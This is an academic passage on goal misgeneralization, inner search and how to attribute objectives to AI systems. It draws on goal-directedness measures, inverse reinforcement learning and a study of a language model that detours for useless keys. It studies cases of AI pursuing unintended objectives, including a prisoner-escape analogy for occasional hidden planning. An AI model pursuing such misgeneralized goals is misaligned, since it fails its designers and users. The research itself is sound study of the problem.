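This is a good reason not to predict behaviour from a system's internal objective alone, but it is not a problem for a search explanation that specifies all four parts. Here the options are the plans a language model tends to write, the criterion is the classifier's score, the classifier's estimates stand in for beliefs, and the budget is N. Someone who knew these things could predict the endless cleaning, and could also predict that a larger N would make it more likely. The cleaning would still be a serious departure for the hospital, since no patient would get an operation.

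### A lander that fails without searching

The argument that departures don't require search uses a "switch-case" agent, named after a programming construct that picks one of several blocks of code according to the value of a variable. The agent repeatedly observes the world, classifies what it observes as one of a fixed list of states, and performs the sequence of actions stored for that state, without ever comparing one action with another.

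Suppose such an agent controls a simulated lunar lander. It earns reward for touching down on the landing pad, which is whatever stretch of ground lies between two flags. In training the pad is also always red, and the lander learns three rules:

- If there is red ground to the left, run the left thruster at 45% and the right thruster at 50%.
- If there is red ground to the right, run the left thruster at 50% and the right thruster at 45%.
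- If there is red ground directly below, run both at 35%.

The unequal thrust steers the lander towards the red ground, and the lower setting brings it down. After training, the lander encounters a blue pad and a red crater nearby. Without any search, it flies to the crater and lands neatly inside. It has kept its skill but failed the specified objective.

We could describe the lander as mistaken about where the pad is, or as having red ground as its objective. Both descriptions fit its behavior. Calling it mistaken suggests that better information would correct its behavior, but the lander already locates the red ground perfectly.

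People who find this example persuasive often prefer to talk about malign generalization. A system generalizes malignly when, in new situations, it does something other than what it was meant to do, with results so bad that its designers would rather it had failed completely. Inner optimizers are only one possible cause of this.

A lander with three rules poses little danger, but the same design could be far more capable if its stored action sequences were subroutines that prove theorems or find the fastest route to Paris. Some of these subroutines would search. If the outer loop calls the wrong subroutine because it relies on a colour, the fault is in the loop's rules, and every search may be working as intended.

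Defenders of the search account can describe the larger agent as an optimizer with a piecewise objective, one that differs between circumstances. Such an objective may still be simple. A researcher could read the fixed rules first and then study the search carried out under them. The harder case would be a system whose search changes its objective, which then changes its search, as seems to happen in people.

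A piecewise objective can become as long as the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Suppose someone agrees to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. We could say that she maximises the chance of being a doctor after heads and a lawyer after tails, but this adds nothing to saying that she follows an instruction with two cases. The difference between pursuing an objective and following instructions also matters for inspecting networks. A tool for finding explicit objectives might find nothing in the lander, and a researcher who relied on it could wrongly conclude that the lander was safe.

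Defenders also argue, tentatively, that capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk need optimization somewhere. The lander example doesn't refute this, because several of the subroutines that do the impressive work in its scaled-up version use search. The example shows that the fault can lie outside any search, but not whether a very capable system could do without search.

A system also does not have to search all the time for its search to matter. In one analogy, a prisoner spends 23 hours a day reading, exercising and talking to friends, and one hour planning an escape. Her typical day looks much like that of a prisoner who never thinks about escaping, but the prison needs nearly the same precautions against her as against someone who plans all day.

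### Telling the two models of the lander apart

Whether the lander's rules amount to an objective depends partly on what "objective" means, but the two models of the lander make different predictions. Suppose that in the search model, the lander considers many sequences of thruster settings, predicts where each would take it, and picks the one that ends closest to red ground. In the heuristic model, it follows the three rules. Training included no obstacles or faults.

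| Change after training | Search for red ground | Three rules |
|---|---|---|
| The pad is blue and a crater is red | Lands in the crater | Lands in the crater |
| A rock pillar stands between the lander and red ground | Flies around or over the pillar | Flies into the pillar |
| The right thruster loses 20% of its thrust, and the lander's instruments show this | Raises the right thruster's setting and reaches the red ground | Drifts right, even when the red ground is on the left |

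Repainting the pad can show which criterion the lander uses, but not whether it searches or follows rules. A lander that relied on the flags would go to the blue pad in either case.

The pillar is more informative only if the lander can see it and the detour fits within its search budget. A lander that looks one second ahead might hit the pillar despite searching. A lander with a fourth rule, to climb whenever rock is close, would clear it without searching. A harder layout would put the lander under an overhang, where climbing fails and the only way to the red ground on the left is to go right first. If the lander handled many such layouts without further training, the heuristic model would need a new rule for each, while the search model could stay the same.

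When the red ground is on the left, the lander steers toward it by firing the right thruster at 50% and the left at 45%. If the right thruster loses a fifth of its thrust, it delivers only 40%, and the lander moves away from the red ground. With a loss below 10%, the rules still steer the lander the right way, but more slowly, and at exactly 10% the two thrusters balance. The heuristic model therefore predicts that, in every layout with red ground on the left, the lander's direction will reverse once the loss passes 10%. A lander that took the damage into account could offset the one-fifth loss by setting the right thruster to 62.5%.

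The lander could recover without searching. A simple controller could keep increasing the right thruster until the lander moved left. To distinguish the two, an experimenter could add a second red patch, farther away on the right, and damage the thruster so badly that the lander can reach only that patch. If its instruments show the fault from the start, a lander that searches with an accurate world model should head right at once, while the controller would first try for the nearer patch on the left. A searching lander whose instruments didn't show the fault might also try the left patch first, so the experimenter would have to check what the lander could detect.

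A lander could also combine a fixed rule, "go to the red ground", with a route planner. It would get around the pillar and out from under the overhang, then land in the crater. We could predict its route by modelling its search, but we would need to know the rule to explain why it landed in the crater.

### How the positions have moved

The founding papers on goal misgeneralization dropped the requirement that a system search internally, so the three-rule lander would count as an example. This made the failure much easier to study, because researchers could show that it had occurred without examining a network's internals.

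Belrose and Pope went further in 2024. They hold that talk of goals only summarises patterns of behaviour, and that networks learn heuristics which different contexts activate. On this view, we should predict a system's goals from the behaviour in its training data. But they acknowledge that training data may contain conflicting patterns, and that it is an open question which will prevail in unfamiliar situations. Explaining a departure requires answering that question.

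*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes a related complaint, that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares offer no theory that data could falsify when they argue that AI systems trained by methods like today's will have preferences very different from human ones. The complaint applies to any argument that predicts only that a system will pursue something unintended, since almost any failure would fit, but it applies less to a search model that fixes the options, criterion, beliefs and budget before the test.

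By 2025 there was also direct evidence that training can produce search. Researchers found that a recurrent network trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle that rewards planning, does plan. This supports the original argument for at least one kind of network on one such puzzle, but it does not establish whether language models search or how common search is elsewhere.

Engineers have begun to supply search from outside by running tree-search programs around language models. Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a network might have less need to develop its own search if search is built in. External search is also easier to model, because an observer can read the procedure and its budget from the program. The criterion used to choose between options is harder to find if the program relies on a learned estimate of reward. As Hubinger and colleagues warned, the training data still don't determine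 what that estimate will be in situations unlike those in the data.

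## Attributing an objective from behaviour

Nobody can yet read an objective out of most trained networks, so an observer usually has to infer one from what the system does. The observer assigns this attributed objective to the system in order to predict its behaviour. People assign beliefs and desires to one another in much the same way. *True Believers*, by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, contrasts two views of this practice. On one view, having a belief is like having a virus, an internal fact that outsiders can often guess. On the other, it is more like having style or talent, which is partly a matter of interpretation.

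In Dennett's intentional stance, an observer predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. The observer works out what the system ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, then predicts that it will act to get what it wants, given what it believes. This gives a search explanation its criterion and beliefs, but the observer still has to add a search budget, because real systems can't consider everything.

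The intentional stance is useful when it predicts a system better or more easily than the alternatives. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples: a stone, a thermostat and a game-playing computer. Saying that a falling stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so physics predicts its path more easily. For a thermostat, "keep the room near the set temperature" and "heat when the room is too cold" are about equally simple. The paper's game-playing computer is the policy network of AlphaGo, a Go program, which plays well even with its tree search switched off. A mechanical description of the network would be an enormous list of weights, but "it wants to win at Go" is very short. The network only reacts to the current board position, so an attributed objective can predict a system well without being evidence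 of explicit search.

### Every policy maximises some reward

An observer who may choose any objective can always find one that fits. Take any policy π that picks one action in each state, and define a reward

R(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π receives the maximum reward of 1 at every step, and any other choice gives it less. The policy is therefore optimal for this reward function, even if it only walks into walls. This is the vacuity problem, and the bottle cap that "perfectly maximises" whatever it does is an example.

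Such a reward takes as many bits to specify as the policy it is built from. On an invented grid of ten squares with four possible moves on each, there are 4¹⁰ policies, or about a million, so specifying one takes 20 bits. The reward also takes 20 bits because it repeats the policy square by square, and if someone adds an eleventh square, it gives no prediction there. By contrast, "reach square 7" takes about 3.3 bits to pick out from ten possible targets, and it predicts the move on every square, apart from ties between equally short routes. A reward that is equal everywhere takes even fewer bits, but it rules out no behaviour because every policy is optimal for it.

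An attributed objective therefore has to be short compared with the behaviour it explains, and the observer has to use it to make predictions before seeing that behaviour. In an experiment that illustrates the second requirement, researchers trained a network to find cheese in mazes, always placing the cheese within the top-right 5 × 5 squares. A reward for finding cheese in the training mazes and for reaching the bottom-left square in all others fits the training record perfectly. So do countless other rewards, and predictions based on most of them would look nothing like what the network did. One of the researchers predicted in advance that the network would tend to go to the top-right corner and look for cheese more strongly once there, which is roughly what happened.

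After the experiment, the researchers also sketched a utility function that might reproduce the behaviour. It assigned value to being near the corner, added a bonus for cheese and discounted the future. They also assumed the agent falsely believed that reaching the cheese would not end the game. This could be a good explanation, but they devised it to fit results they already had, so it deserves no credence unless it also predicts behaviour in new mazes.

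### Scoring an objective by its predictions

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned the intentional stance into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). They calculate it in four steps:

1. Fix a utility function U, which gives a number to each outcome, and choose which of the system's decisions to explain.
2. Find every average utility that some policy could attain, from the worst to the best. This avoids assuming that the system is competent.
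3. For each of these averages, find the policy that attains it while otherwise choosing as randomly as possible. This is the least committed policy, because it assumes nothing about the system beyond how well it does.
4. Measure how well each of these policies predicts the system's actual choices, subtract how well uniform guessing predicts them, and keep the highest result.

In symbols, the score of a policy π is

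MEG_U(π) = max over π′ ∈ Π_U of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log (1 / |dom(D)|) ) ].

Here Π_U is the set of least committed policies from step 3, and D runs over the decisions. Pa_D is the information available at a decision, and |dom(D)| is the number of actions to choose from. E_π is the average over what the system actually does. With natural logarithms, the score is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

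Suppose a system chooses between action A, with utility 1, and action B, with utility 0. The least committed policies then all have the form

P(A) = e^β / (e^β + 1),

where β is a rationality parameter. At β = 0 the policy is a coin flip, and as β grows it chooses A more and more reliably. If the system chooses A 90% of the time, the best match is β = ln 9, or about 2.2, which also gives A a probability of 0.9. The score is

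0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.33 + 0.69 ≈ 0.37 nats.

A system that always chooses A scores ln 2 (about 0.69 nats), the maximum for two actions, and one that chooses by coin flip scores 0.

A system that chooses B 90% of the time also scores 0.37, because β can be negative, and one that never chooses A gets the maximum of 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this. They argue that the score measures how unlikely the system's results are to be accidental, and that consistently terrible results are unlikely to be accidental too. They also suggest making the score negative whenever the system does worse than random, which is a simple correction. Without it, a system that reliably annoys the user could score highly for "pleases the user", so anyone reporting the score should also report the sign of β.

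The utility function matters just as much. In the running example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right with equal probability, then goes left or right. The table extends the example to several mice and two candidate utilities.

| What the mouse does | Score for "get the cheese" | Score for "end up on the left" |
|---|---|---|
| Goes towards the cheese 90% of the time | 0.37 | 0 |
| Always goes towards the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
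| Always goes away from the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 |
| Flips a coin | 0 | 0 |

An observer who thought only of cheese would conclude that the fourth mouse has no goal at all.

When a system makes a series of decisions, its score is summed over all of them. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in a standard environment where the current state contains everything relevant to the future, a single parameter β still describes the whole set of least committed policies. An algorithm can find the best policy in this set by raising β when the system earns more utility than the model policy and lowering it when the system earns less. If the observer has no particular utility in mind, the algorithm can also adjust the utility, and the score is then the highest that any utility in the chosen family gives.

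They tested both versions in CliffWorld, a 4 × 10 grid where the agent has to get from the top-left corner to the top-right without falling off the cliff between them, while wind sometimes pushes it an extra square upwards. With one goal square, an optimal policy scored 37.8 nats for the true reward. When they widened the goal to three squares, an optimal policy's score fell to 16.8, because more policies reach a larger target, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. But when the algorithm could choose the utility, the score stayed between 32 and 36 throughout. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a utility that rewarded only those squares predicted its path better than the true reward did. So the best attributed objective can be narrower than the specified objective even when the agent is doing what it was rewarded for.

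Another result shows that a low score is hard to interpret. Agents that usually took the best action but moved at random 10% of the time scored only 2.4 for the true reward, compared with 26.1 for a freely chosen utility. The likely reason is that MEG assumes serious mistakes are much rarer than minor ones, whereas these agents were as likely to make a mistake beside the cliff as anywhere else. They pursued the reward most of the time, but MEG's model of how they chose actions was wrong.

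MEG addresses the vacuity problem by letting the observer exclude the system's own actions from the utility. If the utility can depend on actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in scoring a language model on the text it writes. Utilities over outcomes are harder to fit to arbitrary behaviour. MEG scores also can't always distinguish a final goal from a step towards it. If a system's actions can affect a distant outcome, such as next week's events, only through a nearer one, such as tomorrow's events, the system scores at least as high for the nearer outcome.

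### Goal-seeking against a mechanical rule

Uniform guessing is easy to beat. An agent that just walks to the nearest key would score well on a utility for keys, even though a simple rule predicts it equally well. Orseau and colleagues compare goal-seeking with rules directly. They define a device as a system that maps its inputs to actions, and an agent as one that takes the best action for some goal, apart from occasional random mistakes. They give each description a prior probability of one half, then apply Bayes' rule to the observed actions:

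P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

M_g is the probability of those actions averaged over all the agents under consideration, and M_d is the same average for the devices.

They steered a triangle around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device family included every rule that determines the next move from the previous move and the kind of cell directly ahead, about 10¹⁴ rules. The agents had only four possible goals, one for each balloon. The table gives each description's score, −ln M, in nats, and lower scores are better.

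| Path of the triangle | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for magenta, then green (one fixed goal allowed) | 64.5 | 92.1 |
| The same path (changes of goal allowed) | 64.5 | 30.3 |
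| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The direct path to the magenta balloon gives a difference of 6.9 nats, which means odds of nearly 1,000 to 1 in favour of an agent. The slow route to the blue balloon also counts as goal-directed, because a rule that looks only one cell ahead would be very unlikely to reach it.

The verdicts depend heavily on what each family contains. On the path towards magenta and then green, the device description wins easily if agents must keep one goal, but loses easily if they may change it. The device family is also very limited. It excludes the simple rule "walk to the nearest balloon", because that requires seeing more than one cell. A triangle that followed this rule would probably count as an agent.

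For the random path, the calculation gives a 92% probability of a device, which only means that the device description is the less bad of the two. Both do worse than guessing each of the four moves with equal probability, which would take 100 × ln 4, or 138.6 nats.

Orseau and colleagues also outline a general version that considers every possible program and gives shorter ones more weight. But a program can include a planner, so any agent can be described as a device by adding a planner of fixed length. Penalising programs for their running time makes this harder, but it unfairly favours agents, because the method doesn't penalise the time they spend planning. To compensate, Orseau and colleagues suggest doubling the penalty for the length of an agent's goal. This is only an example, and a different penalty could reverse the result in close cases.

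### Goal-seeking against random policies

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, don't look for a particular objective. They compare two ways of producing a policy. One picks an action at random for every state. The other picks a random reward and then a policy that is optimal, or nearly so, for that reward. The goal-directedness of a policy π₀ is the ratio

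G(π₀) = P(π₀ | random reward) / P(π₀ | random policy).

For example, suppose a robot lives in two rooms and at each step either stays where it is or switches rooms, so it has four possible policies. Each room has a random reward for being in it. Barring ties, the best policy is to go to the better room and stay. "Go to room A and stay" and "go to room B and stay" are therefore each optimal half the time, while a random choice among the four policies would pick each a quarter of the time, so both have a ratio of 2. "Never move" and "always switch" have a ratio of 0 because neither is ever optimal.

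In larger environments nobody can list all the rewards, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier on equal numbers of policies of both kinds. If the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from a random reward, the ratio is p / (1 − p). A probability of 0.8 gives a ratio of 4.

One way to deal with the vacuity problem is to use sparse rewards, which are nonzero for only a few states or moves and are therefore shorter to specify. The other version of the ratio replaces one of the two groups with policies drawn from sparse rewards. Across 10,000 random ten-state environments, simple features of a policy helped to tell optimised policies from random ones. The most useful feature was whether the policy got stuck repeating an action that left it in the same state, which optimised policies did less often.

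The ratio can be evidence that a policy has some objective, but it doesn't identify which one. In the two-room example, the robot that prefers A gets the same score as the robot that prefers B, although they do opposite things. To predict where a robot will go, an observer would still need to find out which objective it has.

Xu and Rivera also tried the idea on Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They fine-tuned copies of it on maths problems, scoring some copies on every token and others on only one or ten random tokens. A classifier that read the models' internal activity could largely tell them apart, including models trained on a different set of maths problems. This shows that sparse scoring leaves a detectable trace inside a model, but it is very weak evidence about goals, because the experiment didn't test whether the sparsely scored models pursue anything more persistently than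 the others.

### A language model in a grid world

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested an agent that received its objective in words. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, a complete text map of a grid and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, and from completely open to maze-like. They used ten grids for each combination of size and wall density, and the model attempted each grid ten times.

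The model's moves were optimal 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. They were always optimal on open grids, but only 66.6% of the time in full mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. These results fit a model that aims at the goal but makes more errors on harder routes.

The researchers then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In another layout, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than when there was no key (71.4% against 75.5%).

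"Reach the goal by the shortest route" doesn't predict a preference for keys. The researchers suspect that the model learned from its training text that keys usually help in games, and that the prompt doesn't fully suppress this association. To account for the preference, an observer could add a small value for keys to the attributed objective, or attribute to the model a belief that the key might be needed or a habit of moving towards keys. The results don't distinguish between these explanations. Varying the length of the detour, or telling the model explicitly that the key does nothing, would help.

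Arghal and colleagues also examined how the language model represented the map. They trained a small network, called a probe, to predict the contents of each cell from the model's internal activity before it began reasoning. The probe was right for roughly 70% of cells. It usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions but was poor at locating walls.

The researchers then compared the model's moves with the best moves on this decoded map. On average, 82.5% of its moves were optimal on the decoded map, as were 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real map. They conclude that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

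The evidence for that conclusion is suggestive but not strong. Averaged over the grid sizes, about 87% of the moves were optimal on the real map, so the real map predicted the model's behaviour better than the maps decoded as its supposed beliefs did. The researchers attributed this to forcing the probe to name a single location for the agent and for the goal. When they allowed several candidate locations, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real one, but extra candidates also make more moves count as optimal.

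It is also unclear whether the model uses the information the probe finds. The researchers replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity from grids where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Changing a single layer at the positions where the probe reads the map had no effect on the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced activity in every layer at once, either at the tokens that described the grid or at the token just before the answer.

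Other probes could partly predict the model's next moves. After the model had reasoned, the best probe predicted the first move correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before the model reasoned, the probe predicted all of the first five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. But random guessing is a weak baseline here, because routes through a grid often repeat the same move several times.

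### What the observer has to choose

All these scores, and what they mean, depend on choices the observer makes before measuring anything. *Agents and Devices* presents its probability as subjective for that reason. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because behavioural measures build in assumptions about what goals and agents are. Some attributions can still be better than others, since two observers who disagree about what counts as a goal can agree on whose model better predicted the next hundred moves.

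The observer has to choose the candidate utilities, as the example of the mouse that always goes left shows. In the two-room example, "never move" scores 0 if rewards belong to rooms, but above 0 if they belong to individual moves, because some rewards then make staying put the best policy. Arghal and colleagues compared the model's moves with a goal they had put in the prompt, and they noticed the model's attraction to keys only because they also thought to measure movement towards them.

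The MEG score also depends on how the observer divides up the actions. The same behaviour can be described as one decision ("go to the door") or as twenty steps, and the maximum score grows with every further decision. For a single decision, the maximum is 0.69 nats with two available actions and 1.39 with four. A higher score may therefore just mean that the system had more options or faced more decisions.

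The environment matters most for explaining departures. MEG describes behaviour only in the situations where the observer measures it, and calculating it requires the ability to run other policies there. In the training corridor with two keys and four chests, the key-ranking agent and the chest-ranking agent make the same moves, so every measure based on their moves gives them the same score. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment might separate true goals from ones that merely coincided with them, though they leave this for future work. Even then, several objectives may fit everything a system does. The two agents would get different scores in the later corridor, where keys are plentiful, but an observer would have to suspect that keys mattered before building such a corridor.

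## What behaviour alone cannot reveal

Inverse reinforcement learning studies how far observed choices reveal an objective. It looks for a reward that would explain those choices, reversing ordinary reinforcement learning, which looks for a policy that earns a given reward. Researchers mostly want to use it to learn what people prefer, but the mathematics applies equally to a trained network.

### Many rewards fit one policy

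Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards make a given policy optimal. There are always many, including a reward of zero everywhere. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that best separates the observed policy from worse ones. This is a reasonable tie-break, but the behaviour itself doesn't justify it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that the ambiguity remains even if the observer has perfect information about optimal behaviour.

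Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward changes no choice, and neither does potential shaping, which replaces a reward R₁ with

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in s′, and Φ gives every state a score. The discount rate γ is the value of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. If Φ measures closeness to a chest, the agent gets a small extra reward for stepping closer and loses it for stepping away. In an endless episode, these extra rewards and losses add up to the same total on every path from a given start, so they don't affect which path is best.

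Other differences matter only once the environment changes. If agents can't walk through a maze's walls, their behaviour there can't reveal the reward for doing so. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) prove more generally that even an observer who is right about how the agent turns rewards into actions can't guarantee that the inferred reward will have the right optimal policies after the discount rate or the effects of actions change. This makes departures from an objective harder to explain, because they often appear after such a change.

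### The same policy, three explanations

Ng and Russell assumed that the agent chooses well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent as a reward R and a planner p, which takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π.

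Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward, some planner maps that reward to π. The proof uses the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. Without some assumption about the planner, then, behaviour places no restriction on the reward.

Suppose an agent in a maze repeatedly reaches forks with a key down one path and a chest down the other, and always goes to the key. The following three pairs are compatible with this behaviour.

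| Planner | Reward | Key on the left | Key on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the path with the highest reward | Key 1, chest 0 | Goes left | Goes right |
| Takes the path with the lowest reward | Key −1, chest 0 | Goes left | Goes right |
| Follows the rule "go to the key" | Zero everywhere | Goes left | Goes right |

The second pair can be constructed for any planner p, however far ahead it looks, and not just for simple forks. We can define a perverse planner −p by −p(R) = p(−R). The pair (−p, −R) then gives the same policy as (p, R), because the two minus signs cancel.

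All three pairs predict the same move at every fork, including forks nobody has built. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so there is nothing left to predict. The ambiguity matters when someone wants to use the objective for something other than prediction. A helpful assistant should give this agent keys according to the first pair and keep keys away from it according to the second, and the third gives the assistant no guidance. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result showing that whatever an assistant does without knowing the reward, there is some reward for which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible assistant could.

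A developer trying to repair the agent has a similar problem, because letting it search for longer helps only if it is trying to reach chests and searching badly. The change won't fix an agent that is already good at finding keys and is pursuing those instead.

### Why simplicity does not choose

Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring the simplest planner and reward function compatible with the behaviour doesn't pick out the right pair. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair.

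Whatever the correct pair is, running its planner on its reward produces the policy, so a short addition to the pair's program gives a program for the policy. Another short addition presents that policy as a fixed rule with zero reward. If the correct pair takes 10,000 bits and the additions together take 100 (invented numbers), the fixed rule takes at most 10,100. The perverse pair only adds two minus signs to the correct pair's program.

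Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that for a person the correct pair is probably longer than the fixed rule, because it has to specify which choices were mistakes and how large they were. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct pair would have to include such details for every bias. Views about which choices are rational also differ between people and cultures, and a person's own view sometimes changes. This part of the argument is an informal conjecture, and it may not apply to a trained agent, which could have a short objective and a simple planner. Even then, simplicity wouldn't distinguish that objective from its negative.

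Other versions of the preference for simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the fixed rule, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting only the reward's complexity favours the fixed rule, since no reward is simpler than zero. Limiting only the planner's complexity allows a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, combined with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude these extremes but allow mixtures of them.

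A preference for short objectives can still help with prediction, as it did with the vacuity problem. But we can also describe a program with a short planner and a short objective as one fixed rule that contains a search, and we can't tell from the program's length which description is right.

### What further assumptions can do

People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which objectives are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody could learn them from observation alone. A simple example is the assumption that agents don't systematically choose the worst available option, which would rule out the perverse pair.

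This wouldn't always be enough, because sensible planners with opposite objectives can act the same way. In a poker example from the same paper, a player holds two kings, and the cards on the table give her a full house of kings and tens. Her opponent, Bob, can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and have judged her chances from the cards. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the tens. The two rewards are exact opposites for this hand, and in both cases she plans sensibly given what she believes.

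Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at how she decides. One algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. The difference is obvious in a program with clearly named variables, but in a brain or a trained network someone first has to work out what the internal quantities represent. Her behaviour in other situations could also help, such as a hand where she has seen Bob's cards. If she then folds whenever she would win, a desire for money is a poor explanation of her play, unless she is bad at poker.

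### When the assumed planner is wrong

Most methods assume one of three planners. The optimal planner always takes a best action. The Boltzmann-rational planner takes each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the future reward the action makes possible and β is a rationality parameter like the one in MEG. The maximal causal entropy planner maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. Real agents match none of these exactly, so Skalse and Abate asked how wrong the assumed planner can be before the inferred reward is wrong too.

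The optimal planner tolerates no error in the observer's assumptions about how the agent plans. The Boltzmann planner tolerates much more. If the observer assumes it, the inferred reward still has the right optimal policies as long as the real agent gives every action some chance and the best action the highest chance. But to recover how the agent ranks all policies, including the bad ones, the observer can be wrong only about β. The third planner falls between these two.

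None of the three is robust to a wrong discount rate. Suppose an agent can have prize A now or prize B two steps later, and it takes A. Its true rewards are 1 for A and 3 for B, but it discounts by half at each step, so B is worth only 0.75 to it now. An observer who assumes a discount rate of 0.9 calculates that B's reward must be less than 1/0.81, or about 1.23, and may well conclude that the agent prefers A, even though it takes B when both prizes are equally close.

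Under the 2022 result, any change in the optimal policies counts as a failure, even though a slightly wrong discount rate might still give a nearly right reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measured the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. They removed differences that never affect the ranking of policies, such as those produced by potential shaping, then rescaled what remained. A distance of 0 means that two rewards rank all policies the same way. Even by this more lenient standard, they found that very mild errors in the assumed planner can lead to very large errors in the reward.

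Suppose an agent with a single choice takes option A 51% of the time. Under a Boltzmann model, we would infer that it prefers A. If a small quirk that the model leaves out lowers the rate to 49%, we would infer that it prefers B. Because the distance measure does not depend on scale, the two inferred rewards are exact opposites, at a distance of 1. The example is extreme because the agent barely has a preference. Inferences from clear and frequent choices should be much harder to overturn.

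Wrong assumptions about the agent's options can matter too, and Freedman and colleagues, whom Skalse and Abate cite, found that they are sometimes catastrophic. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) acknowledges that better psychology can improve the assumed planner, but no realistic model of behaviour will be free of error. Methods that fit a limited planner to the data, discussed later, reduce the problem but don't remove it.

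### Predicting actions from an unknown world model

An observer who only wants to predict an agent's behaviour may not need to recover its reward. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that the observer knows the agent's objective but not its world model, and that the agent plans perfectly. They ask what the agent's behaviour in one environment implies about its choices in another.

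Bellot and colleagues represent the world model as a structural causal model, which is a set of rules that each calculate one variable from other variables and hidden factors. The model gives the probability of each outcome and what would happen if someone forced a variable to take a particular value. They claim only that a network's behaviour fits these rules, not that the network contains them.

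Grounding connects the agent's beliefs to the data. An agent is grounded in an environment if, for every decision it could take there, its world model gives the same probabilities for all the variables as the environment does. Grounding may be a reasonable assumption for an agent that has trained there for a long time. But a grounded agent can still be wrong about what would happen in other environments, because different causal rules can produce the same probabilities.

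An agent is weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision, whichever valid world model the agent has. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every decision except one. When there are only two decisions, the two definitions are equivalent.

Their Theorem 1 covers environments that differ from training because someone has fixed certain variables Z at a value z. Let Y be the agent's utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let c be what the agent observes before it decides. P_d and E_d are probabilities and averages in training when the agent takes decision d. For each decision, let u_d = 1 − P_d(z), the share of training cases in which Z had some other value. Let g_d = P_d(c, z) E_d[Y | c, z], the part of the average utility that came from cases matching both c and z. The observer can then work out two numbers:

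lowest(d) = g_d / (P_d(c, z) + u_d)

highest(d) = (g_d + u_d) / (P_d(c, z) + u_d).

These are the lowest and highest expected utilities of d under any valid world model. The observer can rule out a decision d\* if and only if some other decision d satisfies lowest(d) > highest(d\*). The gap between lowest(d) and highest(d) comes from u_d, because the data don't include what would have happened in those cases with Z fixed at z.

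If the agent observes nothing before deciding and Y is either 0 or 1, the condition becomes

P_d(z, Y = 1) > P_d\*(z, Y = 1) + 1 − P_d\*(z).

Whenever the condition fails for every pair of decisions, Bellot and colleagues can construct valid world models that favour opposite choices.

### Two world models of one clinic

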